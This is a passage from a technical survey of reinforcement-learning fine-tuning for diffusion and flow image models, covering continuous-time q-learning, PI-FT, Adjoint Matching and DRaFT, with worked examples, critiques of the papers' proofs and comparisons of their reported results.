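The mean $\mu_\theta$ is the score network under training, and the researchers choose the variance $\Sigma_t$ by hand.

The effect of this exploration noise on the images vanishes as the steps shrink. With $\sigma^2=2$, 50 steps per unit of time, and exploration noise with a standard deviation of 1, the exploration noise moves each number in the image by about $2\times0.02=0.04$ per step, while the SDE's noise moves it by about $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$. With 5,000 steps per unit of time, these amounts fall to 0.0004 and 0.02. Independent random actions average out faster than Brownian motion does, so in the limit the images follow the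 SDE with the mean $\mu_\theta$ as the score.

Because the density is defined over the score, the sampler itself could be noise-free. The 2024 version includes this case through a parameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that scales the noise, where $\eta=1$ gives DDPM's SDE and $\eta=0$ gives an ODE. DDPO does not work at $\eta=0$. The KL penalty is still a problem. By Girsanov's theorem, the penalty for a given change in the score is $(1+\eta^2)^2/(4\eta^2)$ times its value at $\eta=1$. This factor is about 25 at $\eta=0.1$ and infinite for an ODE, so a noise-free sampler would need a different penalty. The 2025 paper derives its results for full noise ($\eta=1$).

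### Advantage as a rate

DDPO weights each action by its advantage. In continuous time, a single action lasts only an instant and has almost no effect, so Jia and Zhou (2023) introduced a method that measures the advantage per unit of time.

Let $V(x,t)$ be the expected reward, less the penalties still to come, when the current policy continues from the noisy image $x$. Let $Q_h(x,t,a)$ be the same quantity if the action stays at $a$ for a short time $h$ before the policy takes over again. The q-function is

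$$q(x,t,a)=\lim_{h\to0}\frac{Q_h(x,t,a)-V(x,t)}{h} .$$

The one-number example with reward $x$ shows why the advantage must be divided by $h$. Just before the end, holding the action 1 above the pretrained score for a time $h$ raises the finished number by about $2h$. Without a penalty, the advantage is 0.04 for $h=0.02$ and 0.004 for $h=0.002$, but the rate, which is the advantage divided by $h$, is 2 in both cases. At the start, the rate is only 0.74, because the drift later undoes part of the increase.

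By the same reasoning that leads to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

$$q=\partial_tV+\left(\tfrac12\sigma^2x+\sigma^2a\right)\cdot\nabla V+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta V+\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the running reward, here minus the charge for changing the score. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\int_0^T\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid X_t,t,c)\;q(X_t,t,a_t)\,dt\right],$$

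with $\pi_\theta$ for the density of the policy. This is the formula behind DDPO with the sum over steps replaced by an integral, and with the rate $q$ in place of the reward.

Zhao and colleagues keep only the term $\sigma^2a\cdot\nabla V$, on the grounds that no other term depends on the action. Averaging over the Gaussian exploration noise turns the gradient into

$$\mathbb E\left[\int_0^T\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\sigma(t)^2\,\nabla V(X_t,t)\,dt\right].$$

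So the update moves the score in the direction that increases the value fastest, and the exploration noise serves only to estimate that direction.

Leaving out the other terms is a mistake if the penalty is meant to constrain the policy. The immediate penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sigma^2\lVert\mu_\theta-s_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$, depends on the policy's score. The value function includes later penalties, but the printed update has no term that opposes the immediate change. In the one-number example, the value rises with $x$ at the rate $e^{-(1-t)}$ regardless of the push the policy applies at each time. The update would therefore increase the push forever, while the correct one stops at $2e^{-(1-t)}$. DPOK makes the opposite simplification, keeping the immediate penalty and ignoring the effect on later ones. The omission can hardly have mattered in the image experiments, because the penalty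 was extremely weak.

### The clipped update and the return of time steps

To reuse each batch of pictures for several updates, Zhao and colleagues borrow PPO's clipping. They maximise

$$\mathbb E\int_0^T\min\big(\rho_tq,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,q\big)\,dt,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid X_t,t,c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid X_t,t,c)} ,$$

where $\rho_t$ now stands for the ratio between the new and old policies' densities. In DDPO this ratio compares two densities for the next image, so the step length affects it. Here it compares two densities for a score at time $t$, and the step length does not enter.

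The algorithm still has to run on a computer. In each round, the current model generates pictures in finite steps, and the value network learns to predict the rewards that followed from the stored noisy images. For each stored step, the computer then draws several random changes to the score. It estimates the rate of advantage of each change from the value network:

$$\sigma^2a\cdot\nabla V(x,t)\approx\frac{V(x+\eta'\sigma^2a,\,t)-V(x,t)}{\eta'} ,$$

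where $\eta'$ is a small number. Finally it adjusts the score network with the clipped objective, summed over the stored steps. Time is therefore discrete in the simulated paths, the sums of penalties and the estimated integral. What stays continuous is the definition of the action and of its advantage.

Zhao and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for their results. A discrete-time method optimises an objective that contains the step error, so its best policy may be far from the best one in continuous time. Their method uses steps only to estimate a gradient, and under suitable conditions the resulting error is at most a polynomial in the step length. But DDPO's objective also approaches the continuous one as its steps shrink, so the argument would need to show that their method's error is smaller than DDPO's at 50 steps, and it does not.

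The update differs more from DDPO in how it uses the value network. None of the randomly changed scores produces a picture, so the reward affects the score network only through the slope of $V$. If that slope is wrong, the update's estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction, whereas DDPO's come from actual rewards and are noisy but right on average. The update's estimates are also noisy, because for an image of 16,384 numbers, a single random change gives an estimate of the slope whose error is typically about 128 times as large as the slope. Differentiating the value network would give its slope directly, but the researchers preferred to estimate it from differences because this also works for rewards without a gradient and saves computation.

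### A false equality

The paper presents its penalty as the KL divergence between finished pictures. Its first theorem states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})=\mathbb E\int_0^T\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}\,\lVert\mu_\theta-s_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2\,dt .$$

The right side is the divergence between whole paths, which is generally larger.

The one-dimensional process $dX_t=-X_t\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_t$ gives a counterexample when a push of 1 is added to the drift during the first half and a push of −0.61 (exactly $-e^{-1/2}$) during the second. The second push cancels what remains of the first, so the final values follow the same standard Gaussian as they would without the pushes. The left side of the theorem is therefore 0, while the right side is 0.17.

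The proof wrongly equates the probability ratio of two whole paths with the ratio for the images at their ends. Its last line is an inequality, which is correct.

Either way, the algorithm penalises divergence from the pretrained model over the whole sampling path, so its objective is the same as ELEGANT's with the distribution of starting noise held fixed. Even perfect optimisation of this objective would not produce the tilted distribution.

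The false equality also enters the proof of a later theorem, which is supposed to guarantee that clipped updates improve the policy. The update relies on an approximation to the new policy's value, and the theorem bounds the error of that approximation by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\int_0^T\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\,dt} .$$

Even if the proof were repaired, the bound would be too weak to rule out that an update makes the policy worse. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change, so its square root is proportional to the change itself, as is the expected improvement. A smaller step therefore reduces the improvement and the permitted error by the same factor.

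### The value network

Everything in this method depends on a good estimate of $V$, so the design of the value network is perhaps its most useful part. At the end of generation, $V$ equals the reward. Before that, the image is noisy, and ImageReward's output on it means little. But the score network already provides a guess of the clean image,

$$\hat x=\frac{x+b_t^2\,s_\theta(x,t,c)}{a_t} ,$$

with the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ on picture and noise from the first section. Zhao and colleagues apply the reward model to this guess and add a learned correction $F$:

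$$V(x,t)\approx k(t)\,r(\hat x,c)+m(t)\,F(x,t,c) .$$

The correction is necessary because the reward of the average picture differs from the average reward of the possible pictures. If a noisy image could turn into many different good pictures, $\hat x$ is a blurry average of them, and the reward model may give it a low score. The correction must also account for the penalties still to come.

The weights must satisfy $k(T)=1$ and $m(T)=0$ so that the estimate equals the reward once the picture is finished. The paper gives $k=\cos\frac{\pi t}{2T}$ and $m=\sin\frac{\pi t}{2T}$, but at $t=T$ these give the reward weight 0 and the correction weight 1. The formulas work if $t$ is the time remaining, as in the forward, noise-adding process. With noise at $t=0$, they should be $k=\sin\frac{\pi t}{2T}$ and $m=\cos\frac{\pi t}{2T}$.

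Zhao and colleagues compared five versions by their mean squared error in predicting the eventual reward. The table writes $\tau$ for the time remaining.

| Input to the reward model | Input to the correction | Weight on the correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | Noisy image | $1-\cos\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}$ | 2.63 |
| Noisy image | Predicted clean image | $1-\cos\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}$ | 2.51 |
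| Predicted clean image | Noisy image | $1-\cos\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}$ | 0.67 |
| Predicted clean image | Predicted clean image | $1-\cos\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}$ | 0.66 |
| Predicted clean image | Noisy image | $\sin\frac{\pi\tau}{2T}$ | 0.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the reward model the predicted clean image. The sine weight helps further, probably because it keeps the correction strong for longer. Both weights start at 1 and fall to 0, but halfway through generation the sine weight is 0.71 and the other weight is 0.29.

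The starting error of 2.63 is a poor baseline, because ImageReward's scores have a variance of about 1 and always guessing the average reward would give an error of roughly 1. The table also has no row for a network that learns the value without the reward model inside it, as DPOK's did. An error of 0.29 still means the network predicts a good part of the reward, but it doesn't measure how accurate the network's slope is, and the policy update uses only the slope.

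This design takes a lot of computation. Both parts of the network copy ImageReward's structure. The reward part is frozen, while 30% of BLIP's weights are trained in the correction part. Each evaluation runs the image model to get $\hat x$, decodes the result into pixels and then runs both parts. Each stored step needs one evaluation for the original image and one for every random change. By comparison, DDPO runs the reward model once per picture.

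### Tests on CIFAR-10 and Stable Diffusion

In the first experiment, which doesn't involve human preferences, Zhao and colleagues took a DDPM model of CIFAR-10's tiny photographs and trained it to generate well in only ten steps. They used DxMI, a 2024 method that trains a second network to estimate how likely an image is and uses the result as a reward, but replaced only its policy update with their own. The Fréchet inception distance fell faster than with the original DxMI and stayed lower throughout training.

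This comparison changes fewer things at once than the one on Stable Diffusion, so it is better evidence for the new update. But it is odd evidence for continuous time, because ten steps are a very rough approximation to an SDE, and a rule that is exact only for infinitely short steps has no obvious advantage there.

For text-to-image generation, Score as Action fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward, training LoRA weights on eight H200 GPUs. The penalty weight was $\alpha=0.00005$, a twentieth of DPOK's already weak setting, so the penalty did almost nothing to prevent over-optimisation.

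Score as Action evaluated the trained model by generating pictures in 25, 50 and 100 steps. After 20 epochs of training, the average ImageReward curves for the three step counts almost always overlapped. In a separate comparison at 50 steps, the continuous-time method reached a high reward sooner than discrete-time reinforcement learning, and its reward curve was steadier.

The overlap is encouraging and is the paper's main evidence for its central claim. But the DDPO test used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a single prompt with very small gains, so the two sets of curves are not a controlled comparison. The paper also does not test the simplest remedy for DDPO, which is to vary the number of steps from round to round during training and does not require continuous time.

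The faster learning may also have other causes. DDPO has no value network, and adding one had greatly helped DPOK, which works entirely in discrete time. Zhao and colleagues did not run DDPO with their value network or report computing times. Their method learns only from reward values, which is necessary for a fair comparison with DDPO, but it evaluates the reward model far more often and at every stage of denoising.

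It is also unclear whether the pictures got better, because ImageReward was both the only training reward and the only measure of the results. The paper shows example images but reports no held-out reward, human ratings or measure of variety. DPOK's evaluation two years earlier included an aesthetic score and eight human judges. The experiments also used Stable Diffusion v1.5, which was an old model by 2025. Newer flow models normally generate images without the noise that this version of the theory assumes.

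### The case for discrete time

By contrast, Yinbin Han, Meisam Razaviyayn and Renyuan Xu conclude in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* that discrete time is the more natural setting, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which developers normally supply as a discrete-time program. They hold this view even though diffusion has a continuous-time description.

They also treat the score as the control, but inside DDPM's update:

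$$x_{k+1}=\frac{x_k+\beta_ku_k(x_k)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}+\sigma_k\epsilon_k .$$

Here $u_k$ replaces the pretrained score. With the usual step-by-step KL penalty, the best choice satisfies

$$u_k^*(x)=s_{\text{pre}}(x,k)+\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,\sigma_k^2}{\alpha\beta_k}\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\big] ,$$

where $V_{k+1}$ is the optimal value at the next step. The next image on the right depends on $u_k^*$ itself, so this is an equation to solve and not yet an answer. Their algorithm, PI-FT, works backwards from the last step. At each step it starts with the pretrained score, puts it into the right side, and repeats with the result.

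Suppose the gradient of $V_{k+1}$ differs between any two images by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Each repetition then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\sigma_k^2L/\alpha$. If this factor is below 1 at every step, the algorithm converges geometrically to the best control. Han and colleagues prove that the value functions stay smooth throughout training, which other analyses had assumed. *Score as Action* has no comparable guarantee.

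This requires a penalty weight $\alpha>\sigma_k^2L$. A single step with noise of variance 1 and reward $x^2$ shows why. Moving the mean from 0 to $m$ raises the expected reward by $m^2$ and adds a penalty of $\alpha m^2/2$. If $\alpha$ is below 2, a larger shift is always better, so no best control exists. Here $L=2$, so the condition is $\alpha>2$, which is also exactly when the tilted distribution exists. The paper does not estimate $L$ for ImageReward.

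Its experiments favour weak penalties. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on DPOK's four prompts, using ten pictures for each of 1,000 gradient steps. With $\alpha=0.01$, PI-FT reached a higher ImageReward than DPOK on all four prompts with a similar amount of computing. On "Four wolves in the park", they also tried $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$. The stronger penalties made training converge faster and kept the model closer to the original, but they raised the reward little and often produced pictures with fewer than four wolves. The theorem is therefore most reassuring for strong penalties, which improve the reward least. PI-FT and DPOK both use discrete time, so comparing them gives no evidence against continuous time.

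The argument about pretrained models has a good reply. A pretrained model does not come with one fixed chain, because the network accepts any time as input and users run it with various solvers and step counts. Continuous time also makes the equation for the best control easier to solve. As the steps shrink, so does $\sigma_k^2$, the next image hardly depends on the current choice, and the equation becomes the explicit formula $a^*=s_{\text{pre}}+\nabla V/\alpha$. In addition, PI-FT changes only the mean of each Gaussian step, which in discrete time is generally not enough to reach the tilted distribution.

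Han and colleagues concede that continuous time may make training more robust and stable. Their remaining objection is practical. A developer who always generates in 50 steps wants the best 50-step model and isn't harmed if the gains shrink at 100 steps.

### Learning without a pretrained score

The KL penalties described so far all measure distance from a pretrained model, including its mistakes. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, penalise distance from the true score of the training data instead and train from scratch. Their objective is

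$$\mathbb E\left[w\,r(X_T)-\int_0^T\sigma(t)^2\,\lVert a_t-s(X_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt\right],$$

where $s$ is the true score and $w$ the weight on the reward. By Girsanov's theorem, the integral is twice the path divergence, so $w$ corresponds to $\alpha=2/w$.

Gao and colleagues also reward the policy for randomness, by adding $\lambda$ times its entropy at every instant. The best policy then has a density proportional to $e^{q/\lambda}$. Since $q$ is quadratic in the action, the density is Gaussian:

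$$a_t\sim\mathcal N\left(s(x,t)+\tfrac12\nabla V(x,t),\;\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma(t)^2}I\right),$$

with $V$ for the best achievable value. The theory thus fixes the amount of exploration at each time, which *Score as Action* leaves to the researcher. The policy explores less where the sampler already adds a lot of noise.

The true score is unknown, but the algorithm needs only a rough estimate of it at the noisy images it visits. This estimate comes from a weighted average of training examples, with more weight on those more likely to have produced the noisy image. Two networks then learn the value and the policy's mean, which also determines $q$. Over a short step $h$, the change in value plus $(\rho-q)h$, where $\rho$ is the running reward, should be zero on average. Training adjusts both networks to remove any systematic deviation from zero. This method is q-learning in continuous time,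 and it needs neither the reward's gradient nor a slope estimated from random changes.

The tests used a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and a two-dimensional spiral of points. On the spiral, DDPO over-optimised the reward and moved far from the data. DPOK did about as well as q-learning when its pretrained model was good, but much worse when that model was poor. A version with a noise-free sampler trained faster.

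This probably would not carry over to photographs. In two dimensions, many training points lie near any noisy point, so their weighted average is a sensible estimate. When each image consists of thousands of numbers, the nearest training image can receive almost all the weight, so the estimate would steer generation towards copies of the training images. Gao and colleagues describe an extension to prompts, but their experiments do not include text-to-image generation.

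### From images to text

Two members of the *Score as Action* group took the approach to text in July 2026. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models*, study models that start from a fully masked text and fill in the words in any order. A text cannot move by a small amount, so the SDE gives way to a process that jumps between states at random times. The action sets the rates of the possible jumps, and the slope of the value function becomes a sum over jumps,

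$$q(x,t,a)=\partial_tV(x,t)+\sum_{y\ne x}R(y\mid x,t,a)\,\big[V(y,t)-V(x,t)\big]+\rho ,$$

where $R$ is the rate of jumping from the text $x$ to the text $y$.

Zhang and colleagues define the penalty as a divergence between whole paths, so they do not need the earlier paper's false equality. They also offer a version that has no value network and instead compares several outputs generated from the same starting point. They used this version to train LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and Sudoku puzzles. The trained model solved 88.2% of the Sudoku puzzles without seeing worked examples in the prompt.

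## Correcting the bias of the starting noise: Adjoint Matching

Score as Action leaves the distribution of the starting noise unchanged, so even perfect training can miss the tilted distribution. ELEGANT avoids this in theory but needs a second model to relearn the starting noise. Adjoint Matching, a 2024 method from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues at Meta, uses a simpler correction. It sets the noise used during training so that the finished picture does not depend on the starting noise. It also replaces the usual way of learning the control with a regression that uses the reward's gradient.

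### How fixed starting noise biases the result

With fixed starting noise, the best control reweights the pictures reachable from each start $x_0$ by $e^{r/\alpha}$, and it has to normalise these weights for each start separately. By the Feynman–Kac formula, the normalising factor is $e^{V(x_0,0)/\alpha}$, where $V$ is the value function. The best joint distribution of start and finished picture is therefore

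$$p(x_0,x_1)=p_{\text{pre}}(x_0,x_1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-V(x_0,0)}{\alpha}\right).$$

If $V(x_0,0)$ were constant, the finished pictures would follow the tilted distribution. Because it varies with $x_0$, a picture loses weight if its starting noise tends to lead to high rewards.

Suppose there are two equally likely starts. The first leads to a glossy picture 20% of the time and the second never does, so 10% of all pictures are glossy, as in the first section's example. Glossy pictures have a reward of 2, plain ones have 0, and $\alpha=1$. The tilted distribution is 45% glossy. The control can raise the glossy share from the first start to $0.2e^2/(0.2e^2+0.8)$, about 65%, but the share from the second stays at zero. Overall, about 32% of the pictures are glossy instead of 45%. ELEGANT would fix this by using the first start about 70% of the time.

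If no noise is added after the start, each starting noise $x_0$ leads to exactly one picture. The value $V(x_0,0)$ is then that picture's reward, so the exponent is zero and training changes nothing. This is a problem for flow models, which people normally run without added noise.

If both starts had a 10% chance of a glossy picture, however, the control would raise each to 45% and there would be no bias. There is also no bias whenever the start carries no information about the finished picture, because $V(x_0,0)$ is then the same for every start.

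### The memoryless noise schedule

The generating SDE keeps the right distribution at every time whatever its noise level $\sigma(t)$, so one can look for a level that erases all memory of the start. For a flow model with $a_t=t$ and $b_t=1-t$, putting the formula for the velocity into the SDE gives

$$dX_t=\left[\frac{X_t}{t}+\left(\frac{1-t}{t}+\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}\right)s(X_t,t)\right]dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t .$$

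Now run this process backwards, from picture to noise. By Anderson's theorem, the drift changes sign and gains a term $\sigma^2s$, so in reversed time it is

$$-\frac{x}{t}+\left(\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}-\frac{1-t}{t}\right)s(x,t).$$

The score drops out if

$$\sigma(t)^2=\frac{2(1-t)}{t}.$$

The remaining process shrinks the picture and adds noise independent of it. By time $t$ it has multiplied the picture by $t$, so nothing of the picture is left at $t=0$. The generating process has the same joint distribution of start and finish, so its finished picture is independent of its starting noise. This noise schedule, called memoryless, is infinite at the start of generation, falls to $\sigma^2=2$ halfway through, and reaches zero when the picture is finished.

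For other weights on picture and noise, the formula is $\sigma^2=2b_t\big(b_t\dot a_t/a_t-\dot b_t\big)$, where a dot means the rate of change. For a diffusion model, this equals DDPM's usual noise level. The bias should therefore be small in methods that train diffusion models with DDPM's full noise, as long as almost none of the picture remains at $t=0$. The correction matters most for flow models and other noise-free samplers.

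Some other schedules with enough early noise also make the final picture independent of the starting noise. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the schedule above lets people train with noise and then generate pictures with a different noise level, including none.

A model trained with the memoryless schedule can be sampled at any noise level because its score is the one that ordinary pretraining on pictures from the tilted distribution would have produced. In such pretraining, the noisy pictures at time $t$ would have density $p_t(x)\,\mathbb E[e^{r(z)/\alpha}\mid x_t=x]/Z$, where the average runs over the clean pictures $z$ that could have become $x$ when noise was added. The value function instead averages over the pictures that the pretrained SDE would make from $x$. With the memoryless schedule, the two averages agree because the reversed process shrinks the picture and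 adds noise just as pretraining does, so the trained score $s_{\text{pre}}+\nabla V/\alpha$ is the score of that density. With other training schedules, the two averages generally differ.

Let the "images" be single numbers from a standard Gaussian once more, with reward $x$ and $\alpha=1$, but use the flow model's weights. The pretrained flow returns each starting number unchanged. Training with the memoryless schedule should add

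$$\frac{1-t}{t^2+(1-t)^2}$$

to the velocity. If one then switches off the noise, the trained flow turns each starting number $\epsilon$ into $\epsilon+1$, and the finished numbers follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, exactly the tilted distribution. Training with a KL penalty on noise-free paths would have left the mean at 0.

The noise schedule does not depend on how the control is learned. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* that policy gradients can optimise the same objective. Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, also adds noise to flow models during training, but uses its own schedule.

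### From the adjoint equation to a regression

The best push is $\sigma^2\nabla V/\alpha$, so training needs the slope of the value function. Score as Action estimated this slope by applying random changes to a value network. When the reward is differentiable, the chain rule gives an estimate without a value network.

Take one generated path and hold its random noise fixed. Let $g_t$ be the gradient, with respect to the noisy image $X_t$, of the final reward minus the charges still to come. This is the adjoint state, up to a sign. Write $f$ for the pretrained drift, $u$ for the current control, and $\nabla f$ and $\nabla u$ for the matrices of their derivatives. Over a short time $h$, a small shift $\delta$ in the image becomes $\delta+h\,\nabla(f+u)\,\delta$. The gradient at one step therefore follows from the gradient at the next, and in the limit of short steps

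$$\frac{dg_t}{dt}=-\big[\nabla(f+u)\big]^{\!\top}g_t+\alpha\,\nabla\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad g_1=\nabla r(X_1).$$

This adjoint equation is solved backwards in time, starting from the reward's gradient at the finished image. The average of $g_t$ over all paths through the same noisy image is the gradient, with respect to that image, of the expected reward minus the control penalty under the current control.

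Two older methods train a control with this information. The discrete adjoint method fixes the steps and differentiates through the whole chain, as ELEGANT does. The continuous adjoint method first derives the equation above, then solves it in steps. The two gradients converge as the steps shrink.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues rewrote the continuous method as a least-squares problem. At the optimum, $u$ equals $\sigma^2/\alpha$ times the average of $g_t$, so they train $u$ to match this target:

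$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^1\Big\lVert\frac{u(X_t,t)}{\sigma(t)}-\frac{\sigma(t)}{\alpha}\,g_t\Big\rVert^2dt .$$

Here the paths and the targets count as fixed data, and only $u$ changes. This loss has the same gradient as the old one, so at this point it only rewrites the old method.

The new part is a simplification of the target. The terms in the adjoint equation that involve $\nabla u$ add up to $-(\nabla u)^{\top}(g_t-\alpha u/\sigma^2)$. At the optimum, $g_t$ averages $\alpha u/\sigma^2$, so these terms contribute nothing on average and only add noise. Without them, one gets the lean adjoint,

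$$\frac{d\tilde g_t}{dt}=-(\nabla f)^{\top}\tilde g_t ,\qquad \tilde g_1=\nabla r(X_1).$$

The lean adjoint $\tilde g_t$ carries the reward's gradient back through the pretrained model and ignores the control. In the one-number example, $\tilde g_t=t/(t^2+(1-t)^2)$, which equals the slope of the optimal value function. At $t=0.1$ it is 0.12, because the number is still mostly noise and shifting it hardly affects the result. By $t=0.5$ it is 1. With real images the targets are noisier, and the regression has to average over many paths.

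The lean version takes less computation and is less noisy, but its training updates follow the gradient of the objective only at the optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. Training therefore cannot settle on a suboptimal control if the control can be any function, but the proof does not guarantee that a real network will reach the optimum.

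### The algorithm and its shortcuts

For the flow model in their experiments, one update goes as follows.

1. The current model generates 40 pictures in 40 steps each. With the memoryless schedule, a step is $X_{t+h}=X_t+h\,(2v_\theta(X_t,t)-X_t/t)+\sqrt h\,\sigma(t)\,\epsilon_t$, where $v_\theta$ is the velocity under training.
2. The reward model scores each finished picture, and the computer differentiates the score with respect to the picture.
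3. The computer carries this gradient back along the stored path with the lean adjoint equation. This takes one backward pass through the pretrained network per step.
4. It compares the change in velocity with its target and adds up the terms
$$\Big\lVert\frac{2}{\sigma(t)}\big(v_\theta(X_t,t)-v_{\text{pre}}(X_t,t)\big)-\frac{\sigma(t)}{\alpha}\,\tilde g_t\Big\rVert^2 .$$
The factor 2 arises because the drift contains twice the velocity.
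5. The optimiser adjusts $v_\theta$ to reduce the sum, and the next update begins with new pictures.

The last step does not differentiate through the path, so each time point is an ordinary regression problem and a computer can process the time points in parallel.

In theory, the noise is infinite at the start. A computer cannot use infinite noise, so the program uses $\sigma^2=2(1-t+h)/(t+h)$, which starts at 82 for 40 steps. The theory does not require the extra $h$ in the numerator, which leaves a little noise at the end. This noise lets the last steps change more and makes training much faster. The program also computes the loss on only 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten, which matter most for the results.

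The program also ignores terms above a threshold, because the targets for early steps are very large and would outweigh the late ones. Only about a quarter of the terms from the earlier steps stayed below the threshold. A given picture therefore provided no training signal for the control at most early steps, although the theory requires the control to be correct at every time.

### ReFL and DRaFT

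The main alternatives to Adjoint Matching also use the reward's gradient, but they have no KL penalty. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, generates a noisy image and has the network predict the clean image in one step. It then adjusts the weights to raise the prediction's reward score, differentiating only through that last step. The method is fast, but the reward model may score early predictions inaccurately because they are still blurry.

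DRaFT scores the actual finished picture and differentiates through the denoising steps. To save memory, DRaFT-K differentiates through only the last K steps, and DRaFT-1 through only the final one. Training with DRaFT-1 can still change the whole picture, because the same network performs every step. AlignProp belongs to the same family. All of these methods rely largely on early stopping to keep the model close to the pretrained one.

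### Results on a flow model

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues pretrained a text-to-image flow model on licensed pictures and fine-tuned it with ImageReward. They gave each method about the same computing time, 33 to 48 hours on two GPUs, and repeated each run three times with different prompts. They used HPSv2 and PickScore as held-out rewards. To measure diversity, they compared pictures generated from the same prompt using DreamSim, a network that estimates visual similarity.

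The table gives results for noise-free sampling. In these experiments, training was also noise-free for ReFL and DRaFT, but used the memoryless schedule for the three adjoint methods.

| Method | ImageReward (training reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −0.92 | 17.89 | 18.15 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 23.06 | 19.07 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 24.37 | 19.37 | 27.39 |
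| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 24.06 | 19.45 | 36.53 |
| Discrete adjoint | −0.55 | 19.73 | 18.82 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint | −0.25 | 21.34 | 18.98 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.78 | 24.49 | 19.76 | 37.24 |

Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 reached practically the same HPSv2 score, with a difference of 0.12 that is smaller than the standard errors. But Adjoint Matching lost about a third of the original diversity, while DRaFT-1 lost about half. DRaFT-1 also gained far more ImageReward without improving the pictures as measured by HPSv2, which is a mild form of over-optimisation.

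DRaFT-40 is a stronger baseline than DRaFT-1 in this table. Its HPSv2 score and diversity are within the margin of error of Adjoint Matching's, but Adjoint Matching has a clearly higher PickScore.

Stopping DRaFT-1 early did not close the gap with Adjoint Matching, so overly long training alone does not seem to explain it. After 1,000 of its 4,000 updates, DRaFT-1 had a diversity of 38.52, close to Adjoint Matching's final level, and an HPSv2 score of 21.92, but the standard error of 1.63 makes this comparison weak. Noisy sampling gives better evidence. At a diversity of about 35, the shortened DRaFT-1 run scored 23.63 and Adjoint Matching scored 24.95, with standard errors below 0.3.

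Classifier-free guidance widens the gap between Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1. With a guidance factor of 5 in the first section's notation, Adjoint Matching scored 25.50 on HPSv2 with a diversity of 23.48, while DRaFT-1 scored 23.20 with a diversity of 18.45. This may be the more relevant comparison, since almost everybody uses guidance. However, no theory supports using guidance here, because fine-tuning changed only the prediction with the prompt, not the one without it.

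To test the effect of the schedule, the researchers also trained with constant noise, $\sigma=1$. When sampling used the same noise as training, the constant schedule scored 0.01 on ImageReward and 20.75 on HPSv2, compared with 0.88 and 24.95 for the memoryless schedule. The starting-noise bias could explain the lower scores, but so could slower learning under the constant schedule.

### How far the penalty explains the diversity

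Domingo-Enrich and colleagues credit the better balance to their principled penalty. They control its strength by multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1/\lambda$ in the usual notation. The Adjoint Matching row uses $\lambda=12{,}500$, so $\alpha=0.00008$, a penalty nearly as weak as the one in Score as Action. The tilted distribution would contain almost only top-scoring pictures, and an ImageReward of 0.78 suggests that training ended far from that distribution.

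Other runs support this. Diversity fell from 44.62 after 250 updates to 37.24 after 1,000. In a run with a higher learning rate and the same $\lambda$, tested with noisy sampling, diversity dropped from 34.50 to 26.73 while HPSv2 barely moved, from 24.95 to 25.01. So Adjoint Matching can also reduce diversity for almost no measured gain. If training had reached the tilted distribution, the learning rate would not matter. The penalty probably helps preserve diversity, but a good part of what remains seems to come from stopping training before it reaches that distribution.

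None of the methods lowered the held-out scores, so the experiment doesn't show which of them best withstands severe over-optimisation. HPSv2 may also share some of ImageReward's errors, because both were trained on people's choices between pictures from early generators, and no human judges checked the scores. Some of the lost diversity may be welcome, because the pretrained model had a very low average ImageReward and pictures that fail in different ways also count as diverse.

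*A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) used Adjoint Matching to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 on ImageReward with much stronger penalties, taking $\lambda$ between 1 and 100. It plotted quality against diversity for each setting, which is more informative than reporting a single run because almost any method can gain reward by giving up diversity.

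### Does the benefit come from continuous time?

Comparing the two older adjoint methods comes close to the controlled test described in the first section. Both used the same reward, penalty, noise schedule and computing time, but one differentiated a discrete chain and the other started from the continuous equation. The continuous version scored 1.6 points higher on HPSv2. However, the methods differed in more than their treatment of time. The discrete version was unstable at the common learning rate and had to be trained at half that rate, and the researchers report limiting large loss terms only for the continuous version.

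Switching from the continuous adjoint method to Adjoint Matching produced a gain twice as large, 3.15 points. This gain comes from the lean adjoint, which does not require continuous time. The terms with $\nabla u$ also average to zero in a discrete chain whose steps have the best possible means, so one could drop them there too.

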